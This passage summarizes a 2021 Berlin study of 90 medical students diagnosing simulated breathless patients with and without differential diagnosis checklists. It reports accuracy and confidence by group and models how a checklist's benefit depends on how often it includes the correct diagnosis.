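Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, suggest one reason. They asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. Another group wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with the help of a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of the patients. The researchers warned these students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

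| | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | No list | 49% | 59 |
| Wrote their own list | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Had a checklist without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 |
| Had a checklist with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 |

Writing down the alternatives made little difference to accuracy, and the four-point gain could be due to chance. A checklist that included the right diagnosis helped much more, at both steps. Dividing the share of right answers by the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis gives a rough value for r, the chance of ranking the truth first once it is on the list. This was 0.77 for students who wrote their own lists and 0.84 for those with the good checklist. The chance that the truth was on the list, g, rose more, from 0.69 to 0.89.

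With the bad checklist, students thought of the right diagnosis about as often as they did without help (66 per cent compared with 69), but r fell to about 0.65, perhaps because the printed alternatives drew them away from answers they had thought of themselves. The fall in accuracy was too small to rule out chance, but the rise in confidence, about nine points over the control group, was large enough to do so. Students also spent 80 seconds longer on each patient.

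Students with the good checklist listed 3.4 diagnoses on average, compared with 3.7 for students without a checklist, so they benefited from having the right candidate rather than more candidates.

Whether a checklist is worth using therefore depends on how often it includes the correct diagnosis. If it does so for a share c of patients, expected accuracy is 0.75c + 0.43(1 − c). This exceeds the control group's 0.49 when c is above about 0.19, and a list of 17 common causes of breathlessness should easily include the correct diagnosis that often. At c = 0.95, accuracy would be about 73 per cent. The other 5 per cent of patients, whose condition is not on the checklist, would be no better off and possibly worse off, because their doctor might feel surer of the wrong answer.
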